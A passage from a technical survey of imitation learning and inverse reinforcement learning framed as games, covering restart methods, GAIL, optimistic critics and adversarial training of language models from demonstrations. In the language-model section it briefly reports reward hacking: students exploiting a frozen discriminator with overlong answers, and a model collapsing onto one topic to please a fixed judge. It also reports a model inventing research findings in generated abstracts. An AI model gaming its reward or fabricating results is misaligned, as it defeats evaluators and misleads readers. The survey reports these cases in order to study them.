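where c is the logarithm of the number of policies times the number of rewards, divided by δ. This is a demanding condition. With c = 20, N = 100 and M = 10,000, C_B has to be below about 1.39, so the extra data must cover the best policy's states almost in proportion. When expert samples are plentiful, C_B has to be even closer to 1.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested GUITAR in three settings:

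- **A blocked maze.** The expert took one route to the goal, but a wall forced the learner to take another. The learner could score at most 0.9, compared with the expert's 1.0. GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve the task. The adversarial baseline and FILTER both failed.
- **A time limit.** The learner's episodes ended after 50 steps, before it could reach the second half of the maze. GUITAR learned faster than FILTER, but by a smaller margin.
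- **A different body.** The learner controlled a simulated humanoid or four-legged robot with altered joints and limbs. One of the humanoid's thighs, for example, was 50% larger. GUITAR learned faster than the adversarial baseline. FILTER could not run, because the altered body could not be placed in the expert's positions.

In all three settings, the extra data came from the best achievable policy, which had been trained separately. The experiments therefore test restarts from nearly ideal data, whereas a designer would usually have imperfect recordings. In the blocked maze, the reward was also restricted to depend only on the robot's position along one axis, so that it did not penalise the learner for taking a different route. This restriction requires the designer to know in advance that the route doesn't matter.

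Covering all the states of a good policy may not be necessary. In a separate test on the large mazes, restarting from recordings shorter than 500 steps worked as well as restarting from the full dataset, but restarting from the longer ones failed. The shorter recordings were concentrated nearer the goals.

### Restarting without a simulator

MMDP, NRMM and FILTER all require putting the learner in a chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but a real robot can't simply be placed in the middle of a jump at the right speed. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such restarts impractical when a robot is hard to put into a particular state.

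One substitute for starting from the expert's states is to let a cloned policy act for a random number of steps before the learner takes over. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tried this with less than one full episode of expert data, supplemented by data from a noisier version of the expert. The method helped more when the cloned policy performed better, and it had no visible benefit on the humanoid task, where cloning did poorly.

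Hybrid training needs no restarts. Ren and colleagues' HyPE algorithm estimates action values from a mixture of expert and learner data, so the learner sees good states without finding them itself. Its efficiency guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the environment and the class of value functions. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that merely adding expert trajectories with high rewards does not solve the tree problem, because a standard learner would still try every other path to find out that it is worse.

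Ren and colleagues' other algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the transitions and restarts in expert states inside that model. On four locomotion tasks with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER earned the highest rewards, and HyPER used only 150,000 real steps, compared with a million for the other interactive methods. On the large mazes, HyPE alone did worse than behavioural cloning, but it did better than cloning when it could also restart from expert states in the real environment. HyPER did better than cloning without real restarts, and it reached cloning's performance with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts needed.

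These savings depend on an accurate model. HyPER's bound contains a term that grows with T² times the square root of the model's error. For the mazes, Ren and colleagues first trained the model on 80,000 recorded samples, because sets of 10,000 or 25,000 barely covered some areas.

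## Neural network rewards and policies, including language models

The experiments with FILTER used neural networks for both the reward and the policy. A network has no short list of options whose weights a player could multiply, so each player adjusts the network's parameters by gradient steps instead. The direction of the reward player's step survives this change. If a network with parameters θ computes the reward r_θ, the gradient of the reward player's loss is

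E_learner[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)].

For a linear reward, this is the earlier difference in feature expectations. The learner's shortfall still splits into a policy regret and a reward regret, provided the network can represent the true reward, but no theorem now guarantees that either regret is small.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) removed hand-chosen features from the game. The reward player can choose any cost (a negative reward) for each state-action pair, subject to a penalty ψ. Ho and Ermon proved that the learner then keeps its occupancy measure close to the expert's while keeping its entropy high, and that ψ determines how closeness is measured. Without a penalty, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Exact matching is useless in a large environment,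 because a finite set of demonstrations never reaches most state-action pairs. If ψ allows only MWAL's weighted sums of features, the result is Syed and Schapire's game with an entropy bonus.

Ho and Ermon's own choice of ψ turns the reward player into a discriminator, a network D that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Their algorithm, GAIL, repeats three steps:

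1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust D by one gradient step so that it better separates these trajectories from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy by one step of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), using log D(s, a) as the cost.

TRPO is a policy gradient method that limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. If the policy has a separate score for every action in every state, and the action values are exact, a TRPO step is a multiplicative weights update with a learning rate set by the KL limit. If the policy is a neural network that shares parameters across states, the step only approximates this update.

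The earlier expert chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.426, 0.315, 0.173 and 0.086. If the learner chooses uniformly, the best discriminator gives A a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.426) ≈ 0.37 of coming from the learner, and D a probability of 0.74. The costs are −0.99 and −0.30, so the learner shifts from D towards A. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and every action has the same cost, so after successful training the discriminator does not estimate the expert's reward. GAIL also penalises any departure from the expert, even an improvement, so it lacks MWAL's guaranteed advantage v∗.

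On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a two-jointed arm to a target. Ho and Ermon also trained the same policy networks against MWAL's class of rewards, with a reward player that puts all its weight on the worst feature. This version mostly came close to the expert on three simple tasks, but did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. They attribute such failures to features that cannot express what the expert is doing. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward.

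### Guarantees that no longer apply

GAIL's game is convex for the policy player and concave for the discriminator when occupancies and discriminator outputs are stored in tables. When neural networks replace the tables, the payoff is neither convex nor concave in the parameters, so gradient steps can stall away from equilibrium. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) restates a convergence theorem for a method that alternates one round of policy improvement with one reward gradient step. The method reaches the optimum if the reward is linear and the policy computation is exact. A neural network reward is not linear, and training with sampled gradients makes the policy computation inexact.

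The regret bound for the policy player also no longer holds. It assumes that multiplicative weights runs separately in each state. A network shares its parameters across states, so an update that helps in one state can undo progress in another. A second network estimates the action values, with errors of unknown size.

The guarantees for two learning players apply to a mixture of the policies from all rounds. Training usually keeps a single network, often the last, which can be far from equilibrium even with exact updates.

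### Several critics for optimistic exploration

GAIL explores only through the randomness of its policy. Earlier theoretical methods added exploration bonuses, but computed them from visit counts or a matrix of known features, neither of which is available with a network. *IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) instead trains several separate estimates of the action values, called critics, on different parts of the learner's data. Where the critics disagree, the learner uses a low estimate of the cost.

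Suppose four critics estimate the future cost of an unfamiliar action as 6, 7, 7 and 8, and that of a familiar action as 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1. Both sets of estimates average 7. Subtracting each set's standard deviation gives 6.29 for the unfamiliar action and 6.93 for the familiar one, so the learner favours the unfamiliar action.

In the version for tables, each round has four steps:

1. Follow the current policy for one episode of random length, and deal the observed transitions out among the critics.
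2. Update the cost by projected gradient descent, raising it for the state-action pair where the episode ended and lowering it for the expert's pairs.
3. Have each critic estimate every action's future cost, and keep the lowest estimate.
4. Update the policy in every state by multiplicative weights, with factor exp(−ηQ(s, a)).

Step 3 looks only one step ahead and uses the previous round's values after that, so the learner never fully evaluates its policy. This works because multiplicative weights changes the policy slowly, which keeps the old values nearly correct. If each action can lead to at most two next states, the policy player's regret after K episodes is at most

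ln(A)/(η(1 − γ)) + ηK/(1 − γ)⁴ + order √(S²AK)/(1 − γ)²,

up to logarithmic factors in the last term. The first two terms have the same form as the original regret bound for multiplicative weights, and the third is the price of exploration. To cover general transitions, the proof replaces each one with a tree of two-way branches, which can square the number of states. With N expert trajectories, the learner's average shortfall is then at most of order

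√(S⁴A/((1 − γ)⁵K)) + √(S²A/((1 − γ)²N)),

again up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, bringing each term down to 1 takes about 40 trillion episodes and 4 million demonstrations. The bound for Shani and colleagues' count-based method gave 400 million episodes for a similar problem. Both bounds shrink at the same rate as K grows, so the advantage of using several critics is that the idea carries over to networks, not that the bound is smaller.

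The theory also requires many critics, because the lowest estimate must be below the true value for every state-action pair in every round. For the same problem with a million episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 820 critics.

The network version uses four critics. It subtracts the standard deviation of their estimates, up to a limit, from the mean, and updates the policy by soft actor-critic, a gradient method with an entropy bonus. This update only approximates multiplicative weights, so the regret bound doesn't cover it.

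Viel and colleagues added the extra critics to three existing imitation methods and tested them on four simulated robots, with 16 expert trajectories and five runs each. The experts' average returns were 4,061 on Ant, 3,501 on Hopper, 5,237 on Humanoid and 5,580 on Walker2d. The extra critics improved all three methods, which then needed about half as many episodes to reach the same performance. The benefit was clearest on Ant and Humanoid, the robots with the most joints. However, Viel and colleagues set the limit on the standard deviation separately for each method and robot, at values from 0.1 to 100, so some of the gain may come from extra tuning.

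### The KL-regularised step as multiplicative weights

For a language model, we can treat the prompt x as the state and a whole response y as a single action. Training usually penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, often the one it started from. For a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, give the best policy as

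π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / (the sum of the same expression over all responses).

This is the same mirror descent step as before, so it is one multiplicative weights update over whole responses, with learning rate η = 1/β and the reward as a gain. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 1, and β = 0.5. The update then raises the second response's probability from 0.1 to 0.451.

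Multiplicative weights starts each round from the latest policy, so rewards accumulate, and a second round with the same rewards raises the probability to 0.858. If the reference policy stays fixed instead, the exact solution remains at 0.451 however often the same rewards repeat. In that case, the policy player makes a soft best response to the latest reward, as in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and only the reward player carries information from one round to the next.

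Nobody can compute either update exactly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Most recent methods instead use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, usually divides by the standard deviation, and takes a gradient step that makes the better responses more likely.

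A gradient step differs from multiplicative weights even without sampling noise. If every response had its own log-weight, multiplicative weights would change it by η times the difference between the response's reward and the mean reward. A plain gradient step on expected reward multiplies that change by the response's current probability, so a good response with probability 0.001 gains log-weight a thousand times more slowly than under multiplicative weights. Most of the language model methods below train the policy with GRPO, whose updates resemble multiplicative weights but have no regret guarantee.

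### Language models trained from demonstrations alone

The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as the same likelihood problem with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. Several recent methods approach this problem by alternating between updating a learned reward and updating the policy.

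*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a student model using answers from a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, as demonstrations. In its method, GAD, a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's for the same prompt, and the score it gives the student's answer is the student's reward. GPT-4o graded answers to held-out chat prompts on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own answers. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 with GAD and 50.6 with supervised fine-tuning, while the teacher scored 51.7.

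The reward has to keep changing during training. When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, found a similar failure when they used a fixed Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge research abstracts written by the model they were training. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, although Haiku's prompt had named the intended field, biomedicine. A judge trained alongside the model, given only biomedical examples, kept the abstracts biomedical and varied.

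GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers, so it can stop detecting faults that the student may return to. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) fills half of each training batch with comparisons from recent rounds. It also proves that if a response has probability τ under the teacher and probability q among the student answers in the discriminator's training data, the optimal discriminator gives it a score of ln(τ/q) plus a constant.

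This formula shows how much the policy update depends on the discriminator. If the discriminator's score were perfect, a multiplicative weights step from the current policy with η = 1 would give q · exp(ln(τ/q)) = τ, the teacher's own distribution. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher produces two kinds of response with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the student produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If earlier students were evenly split and supply half the student data, the same step reaches only (0.65, 0.35). Old data thus shrink the reward differences between responses but make the reward estimate steadier.

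In tests with two student models, three judges and four sets of prompts, keeping old comparisons beat GAD in all 24 combinations, by 1 to 2 points on average. These results are not independent, because they share prompts and trained models. Ma and colleagues' theory covers the accuracy of the reward under assumptions about bias and variance, but does not address either player's regret.

RARO, from Cai and colleagues, goes further and stores all past answers. One language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic reads an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. GRPO trains both roles, so neither uses a no-regret update. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the store of past answers lowered a small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any one component.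 This fits the earlier point that players who respond only to the latest move can cycle.

Bou and colleagues' method, RAL, uses a separate judge and rewards each answer with the judge's probability that it is a reference answer. RAL trains the judge with ordinary classification steps and skips them when the judge becomes too accurate, so it lacks a regret guarantee for either player. The next table compares both methods with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers and with reinforcement learning from an automatic checker. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

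| Task | Method | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned reward | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | RARO | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics problems, 7B model | RARO | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Four-digit multiplication | RAL | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | RAL | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical formulas from structures | RAL | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

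Fine-tuning does badly at multiplication because the references contain only final answers, while the other methods let the model develop its own reasoning steps. Fine-tuning does best on chemical formulas, where written reasoning may matter less. RAL's small leads over the checker are weak evidence that a learned reward is better, since Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer. The size of the judge had a large effect. On the code puzzles, the score rose from 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alternates the same kinds of update but also needs the expert's written reasoning.

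These methods are most useful where no checker exists. In RARO's poetry test, GPT-5 preferred the 7B model's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for US health research grants from their titles. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract beside a generated one mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. The test measured how closely the abstracts resembled real ones and did not assess their scientific merit. The model had no research results, so it made up the preliminary findings in its abstracts. Its success rate also rose and fell during training, even though Bou and colleagues replayed old answers and smoothed the judge's parameters over time.

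*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, which is closest to MWAL because it keeps named features. PARED describes each response by eight numbers, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, and fits a logistic discriminator to these, their squares and their pairwise products. The resulting reward has 44 coefficients and a constant, so a person can inspect what it rewards. Fitting the discriminator is a convex problem, unlike training a neural network. The reward player would be following the leader if PARED refitted the discriminator to the data from every round, but PARED keeps only the initial data and a buffer of recent responses, so neither player has a regret guarantee.

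Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 demonstrations written for adults or children and measured how often a judge preferred each trained model to the original.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |

The last row shows why the demonstrations still matter when the features are known. MWAL assumes that more of a feature is never worse, but here maximizing two desirable features undid some of the benefit of fine-tuning. PARED's squared terms let it learn that the expert aims for a moderate amount of a feature such as length.

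*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) drops the learned reward and matches the average features of demonstrations directly, much as Abbeel and Ng did, but with features from a fixed network. On coding and translation, the method was as accurate as training with an automatic checker. It has no reward player and is not a no-regret method.

None of these methods returns a mixed policy. GAD, RARO and RAL report the checkpoint that scored best in an evaluation during training, while PARED reports the last one. Picking the best checkpoint avoids the bad phases of a cycle but requires a reliable evaluation, which tasks without a checker may lack.

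### Games over human preferences

Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons between responses, unlike the demonstration game, which uses examples of an expert's behaviour. Lazarsfeld and colleagues name it as an application of optimistic multiplicative weights. Both players choose responses to the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that people prefer one player's response to the other's. Preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no reward can represent because a reward ranks responses from worst to best. The game still has an equilibrium, a mixture of responses that wins at least half the time against any alternative. Multiplicative weights can approach this equilibrium without fitting a reward, by using each response's win rate against the opponent's current policy as its gain.
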